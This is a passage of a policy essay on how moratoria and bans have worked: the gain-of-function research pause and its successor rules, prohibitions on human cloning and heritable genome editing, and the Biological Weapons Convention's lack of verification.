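Whether such research is worth the risk depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose that a line of experiments would save 100 lives a year through better vaccines, and that an escaped virus would kill 10 million people. If the chance of an escape is one in a million each year, the expected loss is 10 lives a year and the experiments are worthwhile. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, which outweighs the benefit. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, had calculated that the danger was greater than most people recognized. He was more concerned about laboratory workers who become infected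 without knowing it and go home than about equipment failure.

The board could make its recommendations in May 2016 without settling that number. It used the evidence to identify a small class of experiments, those likely to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, and proposed that officials review each one before funding it. This was a better test than a list of three viruses because it was based on what an experiment would produce, not what it started with. The White House issued similar guidance in January 2017. The health department adopted its own version that December, and NIH lifted the pause on the 19th, 38 months after it began.

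The assessment therefore changed which experiments needed special approval, but it did not show that the paused ones were safe. Ending the pause did not require such evidence, only the adoption of a policy. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that he would have liked to see the review process working before the moratorium ended.

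Critics also thought the new criteria were too easy to meet. Proposals had to show that the risks were "justified" by the benefits. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright considered this too weak because it did not explicitly require the benefits to exceed the risks. Scientists also had to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. Lipsitch objected that they could always meet this requirement by asking a narrow enough question. For example, only a dangerous experiment can establish for certain whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, but he doubted the answer was worth much, because every natural strain is different.

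### Surveillance and vaccines

Virologists who opposed the pause argued that viruses would keep mutating whether or not anyone studied them. When a surveillance team finds bird flu with an unfamiliar mutation, health officials want to know whether it brings the virus closer to spreading among people, and one way to find out is to create the same mutation in a laboratory. Samuel Stanley, chairman of the biosecurity board, called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist" and wanted researchers to stay a step ahead of it.

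The pause also interfered with vaccine research. Vaccine makers need strains that grow well, and altering a virus to grow faster can look much like making it more dangerous. Science Trends lists work on better seasonal flu vaccines among the projects that stopped. After the pause ended, Kawaoka told CIDRAP that his group had been using a system without live virus to study how bird flu adapts to mammals, and would now propose experiments on the virus itself. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, was relieved that his colleagues' uncertainty was over.

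Supporters of the restrictions replied that the benefits were mostly hypothetical. Lipsitch said that the modified viruses "have done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic" and wanted the moratorium extended to private money. Inglesby pointed out that calling a project surveillance does not make a new virus less dangerous, and that experts seriously disputed whether such projects helped surveillance teams in the field.

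The critics are more convincing about surveillance, since teams could still collect, sequence and test natural strains during the pause, though they lost some help in interpreting what they found. The virologists' complaint about vaccines is stronger, because a rule aimed at dangerous viruses should not stop people from making vaccines against them. Better drafting could have fixed most of that problem. It is hard to name a vaccine or an outbreak warning that the pause delayed, or an accident that it prevented.

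### Four reviews in seven years

In the seven years after 2017, the health department reviewed only four proposals. It approved two in 2018 after changes, funded just the less dangerous part of one submitted in 2019, and rejected one in 2024. Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. If they understood it, most such research was escaping review.

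The definition became a political issue after the Covid-19 pandemic began in Wuhan. An institute there had used NIH money to make hybrid bat coronaviruses, and NIH had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 review applied. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led its infectious disease institute, insisted that it had not. Epstein attributes this quarrel to different uses of the term, with Paul meaning any work that made a virus more harmful and Fauci meaning work that required the special review. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too different from the pandemic virus to have produced it, and the origin of the pandemic is still unresolved. The dispute still changed policy by reviving interest in rules that had received little attention outside virology.

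In December 2022 Congress ordered the White House science office to set a policy for all federally funded work of this kind. The policy, released in May 2024, covered more research than before, though less than officials had first proposed (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). The new definition included pathogens likely to cause moderate disease, because Covid-19 had shown how much damage a moderately virulent virus could do. It also removed the 2017 exclusions for surveillance and vaccine production. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

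Epstein was less satisfied, because the drafters had dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. Without it, scientists could argue that basic knowledge might someday be valuable enough to justify creating a virus that would never arise naturally. He also noticed that the policy applied to modifying "any pathogen", so a scientist who turned a harmless microbe into a dangerous one would not need a review. Replacing "pathogen" with "microorganism" would close this gap.

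### From review to prohibition

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a stricter one. NIH stopped funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that the public should be able to refuse a risk scientists were taking on its behalf.

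The order required the replacement policy within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed and that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virus research. The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. By then the suspension had stopped 40 projects. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen, according to 虎嗅网.

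The definition in the July 2026 policy is the broadest so far:

| Policy | Research it singles out | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | No new money without an exemption |
| 2017 | Enhancing a pathogen so that it is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, except in surveillance and vaccine production | Review by the department before funding |
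| 2024 | Much the same, but including pathogens that cause moderate disease, with no exceptions for surveillance or vaccines | Review by the department before funding |
| 2026 | Seven kinds of result, such as wider host range or drug resistance, in any biological agent, if the consequences for society could be serious | No money, with an outside review of borderline projects |

One of the seven results is the reconstruction of an extinct pathogen, so federal money could no longer pay for recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Under the U.S. Government policy, a single review body, rather than the agency that wants to fund the work, makes the decisive recommendation on whether a borderline project may go ahead. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not dangerous.

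The policy's effect depends heavily on how officials interpret "serious". Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, said that officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. The earlier numbers support their concern about wording, since the definitions changed far more than the experiments did between 2014 and 2025. The government stopped 21 projects in 2014, reviewed four in the seven years after 2017, and suspended 40 in 2025.

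In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, NIH promised to lift the suspension once its own guidance and the new review body were in place. The guidance was due by 17 November. A week after that deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed the policy as awaiting guidance and the flagged projects as on hold. By then the suspension, which was supposed to last about four months, had lasted more than eighteen.

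### Private and foreign money

None of these policies could stop an American company from doing the same experiments with its investors' money. In 2014 the government only encouraged privately funded scientists to join the pause. Congress could have covered them in its 2022 law but limited it to federal funding. The 2026 policy goes a little further by attaching conditions to federal funding. A university that receives any federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous work paid for by others and report it every year. An institution without federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar, though refusing could count against it if it ever applies for federal money.

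American funders have some influence abroad because foreign scientists also apply to them for grants. The 2014 pause held up proposals by Fouchier, who worked in the Netherlands, but it could not have stopped the Dutch government from paying for them.

When the government stops funding a foreign laboratory, it also loses whatever control the funding gave it. NIH's grant for the Wuhan work required the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. Such a condition works only if the recipient reports honestly and on time. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth Alliance, the American organization that held the grant, had failed to report promptly that one hybrid virus made mice sicker than the original did. EcoHealth disputed this. The 2026 policy prohibits all federal funding of life sciences research in countries of concern,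 so NIH will have no contract that entitles it to ask about experiments like these there.

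## Prohibitions on human cloning and heritable genome editing

On 4 March 1997, less than two weeks after the announcement of Dolly the sheep, President Clinton barred federal agencies from funding human cloning. He also asked private funders to observe a voluntary moratorium until a national commission and the public had time to consider the issue (The White House, *Remarks by the President on Cloning*, 1997). The commission reported three months later, but the restrictions stayed in place after that. By 2026 dozens of countries had banned human cloning, and nobody had produced evidence that a cloned person existed.

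Scientists in Scotland had made Dolly by somatic cell nuclear transfer. They took the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep's udder, put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and implanted the resulting embryo in another sheep. Dolly therefore had almost the same DNA as the adult. She was the only lamb to come from 277 such eggs.

Clinton's order required researchers to give up very little. As far as he knew, no federally funded scientist was trying to clone people, and his staff had found biotechnology companies glad to join a moratorium. The biologists who paused their work in 1974, by contrast, gave up experiments they were ready to do.

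### A law with an end date

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission agreed that nobody should try to clone a child, but only because the technique was too dangerous for the child. *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997) left open whether cloning would still be wrong if it became safe. It proposed a federal law that would expire after three to five years, with a report on the science and ethics before then to help Congress decide whether to renew it. The law would still allow researchers to clone animals, cells and DNA.

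On 9 June 1997, Clinton sent Congress a bill to ban human cloning for five years (Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*). The ETC Group, then called RAFI, objected that "a five year ban is no ban at all". It expected the outcry over cloning to fade while companies prepared to profit from the technology.

The end date never mattered because Congress didn't pass the ban. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* says members of both parties proposed bills after Dolly, but none became law. In 2001 the House voted to outlaw cloning for both research and reproduction, but senators disagreed about banning it for research. The Food and Drug Administration has said since 1998 that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission, and some states have their own bans.

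In 1998 Israel passed a five-year ban on human cloning and on using genetically modified reproductive cells to create a child. Its parliament later extended the law more than once. A sunset clause makes a ban easier to end, because the ban lapses unless legislators renew it, but the clause has little effect if hardly anyone wants the ban to end.

### The European protocol and its imitators

The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, "whether living or dead", with no exceptions and no end date. It is based on human dignity as well as on medical and psychological difficulties, so better technology would not remove all the reasons for it. A country can still leave with a little over three months' notice.

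The protocol came into force in March 2001. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, 24 countries have ratified it, and nine others, including France and Italy, have signed but not ratified it. Germany and Britain have done neither, though both prohibit reproductive cloning under their own laws. *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated list by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, puts the number of countries with formal bans at about 46, less than a quarter of the world's total.

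Some early laws had gaps. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, pointed out that Spain and two Australian states had banned procedures that produce identical people. A clone is not quite identical to the original, because the egg supplies a small amount of DNA in its mitochondria, which provide the cell with energy. The Council of Europe avoided this problem by defining people as identical if they have the same genes in the nucleus.

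British lawmakers thought that a 1990 law on embryos already covered cloning. But the law defined an embryo in terms of fertilization, which cloning does not involve. An anti-abortion group, the Pro-Life Alliance, took the government to court, and in November 2001 a judge reluctantly ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the law. Two weeks later Parliament passed a new law that made placing such an embryo in a woman punishable by up to ten years in prison. A higher court then reversed the judge's ruling and held that the 1990 law did cover cloning.

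### The divided vote at the United Nations

In August 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty to ban human cloning. They limited it to reproductive cloning because almost everyone opposed that. Both countries also prohibited cloning embryos for research, but they were willing to leave that out of the treaty and address it later. Cloning for research was often called therapeutic cloning because scientists hoped to grow replacement tissue from the embryos.

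The United States would accept only a treaty that banned cloning for both reproduction and research. Supporters of a full ban had a practical argument as well as a moral one. If laboratories kept cloned embryos for research, someone might eventually put one in a woman's uterus, and it would be hard to stop a pregnancy that had already begun. Annas and colleagues thought governments could nearly eliminate this danger by requiring approval for each research project, banning the sale of human eggs, and preventing stockpiles by forbidding anyone to freeze cloned embryos.

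Neither side gave way, and in November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the discussion for two years (Center for Genetics and Society, *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*, 2003). A year later the delegates gave up on a treaty and agreed to negotiate a nonbinding declaration instead.

The declaration calls on states to ban human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. This could mean that all cloning is incompatible with dignity, or that states should ban only the kinds that are. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records that Russia voted for the text but hoped states would still allow therapeutic cloning. Britain voted against it because it could be read as a total ban. Norway, which had banned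 both reproductive and therapeutic cloning, also voted against it because it saw no merit in a declaration without legal force.

On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005)). Another 36 countries were absent, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*, so 44 percent of members voted for it. Britain and China said they would continue to permit therapeutic cloning under strict controls.

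Singapore's delegate complained that countries opposed to medical research had "hijacked" a unanimous concern about reproductive cloning. A treaty banning only reproductive cloning would probably have attracted far more support. The lack of such a treaty has done little visible harm, because no country has tried to become a haven for human cloning.

### A treaty to preserve the human species

Annas and colleagues, three American specialists in law and bioethics, had proposed a wider treaty in 2002. Their Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would have required countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo or reproductive cells carrying deliberate heritable changes. Countries would also have had to regulate fertility clinics and embryo laboratories, and could not have exempted themselves from any part of the treaty when joining. Each country would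 still have set its own rules for research on unimplanted embryos.

"Protecting the Endangered Human" (2002) called for a treaty because doctors can avoid a national ban by moving to another country. When American lawmakers threatened to stop the physicist Richard Seed from cloning people, he said he would open a clinic in Mexico or join a project based in Japan. The paper also sought to shift the burden of proof, so that supporters of a procedure would have to persuade a legislature to allow it, rather than leaving it legal until opponents showed that it was harmful and persuaded a legislature to act.

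They considered the danger to children a sufficient reason for the treaty, but they also made a more unusual argument about war:

1. If doctors can clone people, some will try to improve the cloned cells' genes to produce "better" children.
2. If this works, a new species or subspecies of human beings will emerge.
3. The altered people will probably see unaltered people as inferior, fit for slavery or slaughter.
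4. Unaltered people may expect this and attack first.
5. The genetic engineer is therefore a potential bioterrorist, and the technique a potential weapon of mass destruction.

Changing a few genes to improve children would not create a new species. Biologists usually treat two populations as separate species when they cannot have fertile children together, and edited people could still have fertile children with unedited ones. They would probably do so, which would spread the changes instead of dividing humanity. Even if some edited families kept apart, they would need generations to become numerous enough to threaten anyone.

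People have committed genocide within their own species, over differences in religion and ancestry that a geneticist could hardly detect. This makes the violence Annas and colleagues feared more plausible, but it also suggests that a ban on editing would remove only one of many pretexts for violence. Hugo de Garis similarly predicted a war over intelligent machines, and in both predictions people attack because they expect to lose if they wait. Genetic change is slower, so governments would have much more time to protect both groups.

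Safe procedures would remove the medical objection, but they would also make a class of genetically privileged people more likely. Someone who accepts the argument about war therefore has no reason to want a ban that ends when editing becomes safe.

### The disagreement of 2015

Governments had mostly settled on a rule against heritable genome editing before anyone could do it. The Council of Europe's 1997 biomedicine convention prohibits inheritable genetic modification, and by the end of the 1990s most bioethicists and governments believed nobody should do it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Right to Design Babies?*. CRISPR later made editing much easier. It uses a short guide molecule to lead an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell repairs the cut, sometimes with a useful change.

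Two groups of scientists published rival statements in March 2015, amid rumors that Chinese researchers had used CRISPR on human embryos. In Nature, Edward Lanphier and colleagues asked scientists to stop editing human embryos, even in the laboratory. In Science, a group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar, strongly discouraged attempts to create edited children but wanted laboratory research to continue. Lanphier ran a company that was developing gene editing for patients' non-reproductive cells, and his group worried that public anger about embryo editing would spread to that work.

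In April 2015 a team in Guangzhou confirmed the rumors when it described its experiments on embryos that could not have developed into babies. Several countries were reconsidering their rules by January 2016, when Bio-IT World's *How the World's Governments Have Regulated Human Genome Editing* (2016) reported on a new survey of laws co-written by Isasi.

An international summit in December 2015 came closer to the Science group's position. According to a later MIT Technology Review article, the organizers unanimously called it "irresponsible" to create genetically modified children without knowing that this was safe. A 2017 report by the American academies was more permissive, describing when a trial might be acceptable. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium*, a trial would require a compelling medical reason, no reasonable alternative, earlier research that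 clarified the risks, and strict oversight.

### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus commonly uses to enter cells.

Clinics could already prevent fathers from passing on HIV by washing sperm before fertilization, so He Jiankui was trying to give healthy children lifelong resistance to a disease they might never encounter. He did not reproduce the natural CCR5 variant known to protect people, and the girls' cells may not all carry the same changes, so it is uncertain whether the girls are resistant. Another woman gave birth to a third edited child in 2019.

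Chinese guidelines had forbidden the experiment but set no penalty for it. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court instead convicted He and two colleagues of practicing medicine illegally. He received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo faces up to seven years in prison.

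One violation therefore led to a stricter prohibition, which was possible partly because the harm was limited to three children and their families. Edited genes can spread only as fast as people have children, whereas an escaped pathogen could have infected millions before any court could act.

The organizers of the second summit, which opened in Hong Kong days after the news broke, still judged trials too risky. But they thought it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials", as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports. Some scientists thought this sounded like an invitation to proceed.

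### A moratorium with conditions for leaving it

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on all clinical uses of heritable editing (Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies*). The geneticist Eric Lander was the lead author, and the other signatories included Paul Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. Their proposal would have allowed laboratory research on embryos to continue.

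They suggested that no country should allow any clinical use for about five years. After that, each nation could decide for itself if it first met several conditions, which Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* describes:

- It would give public notice that it was considering a particular use.
- It would consult other countries and allow about two years for debate.
- It would justify the use.
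- It would establish that there was a broad consensus in its society for going ahead.

The paper explicitly opposed an international ban as too rigid. It proposed that governments promise to wait, with no treaty and no penalties.

Some critics thought the promise was too weak. The science policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy wanted substantial penalties for violators. The campaign group Stop Designer Babies suspected that the moratorium would prepare the public to accept editing, and wanted a permanent ban. The biologist Stuart Newman argued that five years would settle nothing, because animal experiments had already shown that nobody can engineer embryos predictably. The World Health Organization's expert panel did not endorse the moratorium and proposed a registry of experiments.

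The condition about consensus is the hardest to meet. Researchers can measure how often an edit goes wrong, but nobody has defined how much agreement counts as a broad consensus or how to measure it. A determined minority could keep the condition unmet for decades. But each government would judge whether its own society had reached consensus, so a government eager to proceed might declare one after a single favorable poll.

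### What national laws say

Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* summarizes a 2020 survey by two of the group's staff and two researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada. They examined 106 countries and found policies on human genome editing in 96. The survey kept apart editing that leads to a pregnancy and editing that stays in the laboratory:

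| Policy | To start a pregnancy | In the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy on this use | 18 | 56 |

The paper was meant to show that a global agreement was within reach. None of the countries it examined expressly permitted genome-edited babies, but the 75 with prohibitions made up less than 40 percent of the world's countries, and the "policies" it counted included guidelines as well as laws. He Jiankui's experiment had shown how little a guideline might do to stop someone. The paper's table also shows that prohibitions on laboratory research are far from universal. Such research can make editing safer, which would weaken one of the main reasons for banning its use to create babies.

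The United States prohibits clinical trials of heritable genome editing indirectly. Normally a company may begin a trial 30 days after it applies to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency objects. In December 2015 Congress added a provision to the agency's budget that forbids it to consider applications involving embryos with heritable changes and treats such applications as never received, so the 30 days never begin. The provision expires with each budget, but Congress has renewed it year after year.

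### Ten more years

If governments had adopted Lander's five-year moratorium in March 2019, it would have expired in March 2024. In May 2025, three organizations representing the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) quotes gene therapy researcher Bruce Levine as saying that scientists lacked the tools to make editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years".

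The organizations went further than Lander's group on enforcement. They wanted stronger legal prohibitions, no funding or academic rewards for unauthorized work, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials. They argued that few patients needed heritable editing, and the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) warned of an open or underground market for genetic enhancement.

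These organizations have an interest in the outcome. Their members develop gene therapies that treat patients without affecting their descendants, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business. Lanphier was chairman of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine when he called for a halt in 2015. But people in these organizations know the technical problems well, and companies that profit from gene editing have less reason than most to exaggerate its dangers.

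The United States and most of Europe already had bans, so the organizations were in effect asking governments there to keep them for another ten years while public discussion of the risks and possible benefits continued.

Some companies had meanwhile begun gathering evidence for that discussion. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. That November, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) responded to such ventures by rejecting the claim that the technology was ready. In New York, Cathy Tie's company Origin Genomics was testing ways to repair defective genes and hoped to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is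 safe*).

In June 2026, Chemical & Engineering News reported that base editing, a form of CRISPR that changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, fixed some mutations in human embryos but still created others. In August, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the case for waiting at least ten years. It cited safety, the lack of medical need, and unresolved questions about ethics and governance, which laboratory results cannot answer.

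A moratorium can therefore become a lasting prohibition without anyone deciding that it should. Governments adopt it because a procedure is dangerous. While it is in force, its supporters add social and ethical conditions, and legislatures write it into law. People who want it lifted then have to persuade a majority to act, and they have trouble gathering evidence because the law forbids trials in people.

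### Why the bans have held

Nobody is known to have cloned a person, even in the many countries with no law against it, so laws cannot be the whole explanation. Advocates of restraint, including some who want to halt AI, often cite the absence of human clones as proof that prohibitions work.

Medical danger has probably been the most important deterrent to human cloning so far. Annas and colleagues reported in 2002 that only 3 to 5 percent of attempts to clone animals led to a successful pregnancy, and that a third of the offspring died shortly before or after birth. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos made from fetal cells and got two living infants. A doctor who tried to clone people would expect many miscarriages and perhaps some dead or disabled children, which would deter most doctors even without a law.

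Demand has also been low, partly because alternatives exist. An infertile man who wants a child can usually get treatment or use a sperm donor. Couples at risk of passing on an inherited disease can have several embryos tested and implant one without the disorder. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of being affected, so the chance that five out of five embryos are affected is (1/4)^5, or about 0.1 percent. If one parent has a single copy of a dominant disease gene, the chance is (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent. Testing cannot help in rare cases such as a couple who both have sickle cell disease, because all their embryos will have it too.

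Cloning and editing also have little military value. A clone of an army's best soldier would take about 18 years to reach enlistment age and might not want to enlist. A government that abstains therefore gives its rivals no sudden advantage, and Vinge's argument that competition defeats every ban is much weaker here.

It is harder to tell how much moral aversion contributes, because it has always been accompanied by medical danger. The history of in vitro fertilization suggests that it can fade. Many people condemned the technique before the first baby conceived this way was born in 1978, but more than 10 million have been born since. In 2015 Britain made an exception to its ban on heritable changes by allowing doctors to replace faulty mitochondria with a donor's to prevent severe disease. Daughters pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to their children. Doctors in Newcastle reported the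 first eight births in 2025.

If heritable editing became safe and useful, the medical objection would no longer apply, and low demand would largely cease to be a restraint because people would have a reason to want it. Testing would remain a good alternative for most single-gene diseases, but it can only choose among the genes that parents pass on, so it could not match a procedure that changed dozens of genes to protect a child against heart disease or raise intelligence. Military value would probably stay low for a generation, though governments might begin to fear gradually falling behind economically. Gregory Stock, a supporter of genetic enhancement whom Annas and colleagues cite, expected every country to have an incentive to leave a treaty and capture the market.

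Moral aversion would then be the main reason left for banning editing, and the British exception suggests that the ban would be relaxed first for serious diseases. The ban on cloning looks more likely to last, because even if cloning were perfectly safe, it would give most parents nothing they could not get another way. In Gallup's polls, only about one American in ten has considered human cloning morally acceptable.

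## Verifying that a technology has been given up

No inspectors check for human cloning, but so far this has hardly mattered because almost nobody wants to clone a person. Biological weapons are a harder test because both superpowers spent decades developing them. Joy called the American decision to abandon them a "shining example" of relinquishment. His account drew on a talk by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to make that decision.

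### The renunciation of 1969

By 1969 the United States had been working on biological weapons for nearly thirty years. *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (Meselson, 1999) reports that the main research center, Fort Detrick in Maryland, had about 250 buildings and 3,400 employees at the end of the Second World War. A factory in Arkansas opened in 1954 and was still operating when Richard Nixon became president and ordered a review.

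On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and confine its research to defense, such as immunization. It would also support a British draft treaty that only Canada had backed until then. Three months later the government gave up toxins, the poisons that living things produce. It set no conditions and did not wait for the Soviet Union.

As Meselson explains the reasoning, the American program had shown that biological weapons could kill people, livestock and crops over large areas. They had been difficult to create, but other countries could copy them fairly easily. The United States was therefore paying to develop something that would let many states cause destruction on a scale that only a few major powers could otherwise manage, and it gained little in return because it already had nuclear weapons.

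If imitators depend on a country's weapons research, the country becomes safer by ending that research, even if it does not trust its rivals' promises. This is a good argument for stopping unilaterally, but it is much weaker against a rival that can develop the weapon by itself, as the Soviet Union could.

Copying was probably not the only reason the United States gave up its biological weapons. Nixon (1969) did not mention it in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, but spoke of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Many officers also doubted that the weapons were of much use in war. Giving up dangerous weapons that the country did not badly need was easier than giving up a profitable technology would be.

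### What the convention forbids

The British proposal led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Its members promise never to develop, make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless the kind and amount suit a peaceful purpose. They also give up equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the convention forbids everything relevant to it unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, for example, and an army may do the same to protect its soldiers. The rule covers diseases that nobody has discovered yet, so it does not go out of date. But an inspector cannot directly observe a state's purpose. The convention also does not list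 research among the forbidden acts, so states can study almost anything they can describe as defensive.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, partly because the Soviet Union had long refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. Western governments also doubted that inspections could reliably find a biological weapons program. They had decided that they did not want the weapons, so they preferred an unverified ban to none. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation.

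### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly continued its program. According to Meselson, former officials of the program have said they believed the American renunciation was a hoax. The United States had no good way to prove them wrong. Inspections can therefore also help an honest country convince its rivals that it has stopped.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed nearly 70 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the facility, but Matthew Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible for much of the 1980s. The leak remained unconfirmed until the 1990s, when he and Jeanne Guillemin gathered enough information in Sverdlovsk to document the outbreak, as Harvard Magazine's *Battling Bioterrorism* (2002) recounts. Most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind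 of the facility.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the program was far larger than Western governments had thought. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, and Russia declared its past activities to the United Nations. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed in principle to visit one another's military laboratories, but the talks broke down. In 1999 three of the main Russian sites were still closed to foreigners. The American government has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive program, which Russia denies.

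### The protocol and the talks of 2026

During the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add the inspections it lacked through a legally binding protocol. By 1999 they broadly agreed on compulsory declarations and some site visits, though the United States wanted less rigorous rules than Britain. In July 2001 the new Bush administration rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would risk exposing the secrets of American drug companies and the country's defensive research.

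That November the American delegate John Bolton called the protocol "dead" and said it was "not going to be resurrected", according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology. He accused six countries of violating the ban, though two of them had not joined it, and offered nine voluntary measures in place of the protocol.

The Bush administration was right that inspectors would often miss a violation, but repeated inspections are more likely to catch one. Suppose that each yearly visit had a 10 percent chance of exposing a secret program. Over the 17 years between 1975, when the convention took effect, and Yeltsin's admission, the chance of exposure would have been 1 − 0.9^17, or about 83 percent. It would have been lower if every visit missed the same hidden building for the same reason. Meselson adds that inspections discourage law-abiding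 states from drifting toward the limits, and that other governments find it harder to ignore a violation once an international body has exposed it.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group planned 60 days of meetings, with 10 on compliance and verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. Every decision needs consensus. By February 2026 the delegates had agreed that a conference in 2027 should set up a further group on verification, but they disagreed about whether to mention "legally-binding" measures. The United States wanted verification to concentrate on the promises not to have weapons and to destroy existing ones, while many others wanted it to cover more of the convention.

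CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of their final report by late August. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States was still questioning the words "legally-binding". Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

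The last session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Even complete success that week would lead only to more talks about verification, starting some 26 years after the protocol collapsed.

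### Inspections for chemical weapons

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires members to declare their weapons and certain factories and to admit inspectors from an international organization based in The Hague. In its first years, Meselson reports, about 200 inspectors carried out some 350 inspections, including visits to 34 storage sites that held about eight million munitions. The inspectors then watched the owners destroy the munitions. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023.

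Inspectors have had less success with weapons that states do not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but its forces used sarin again in 2017. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none is known to have done so.

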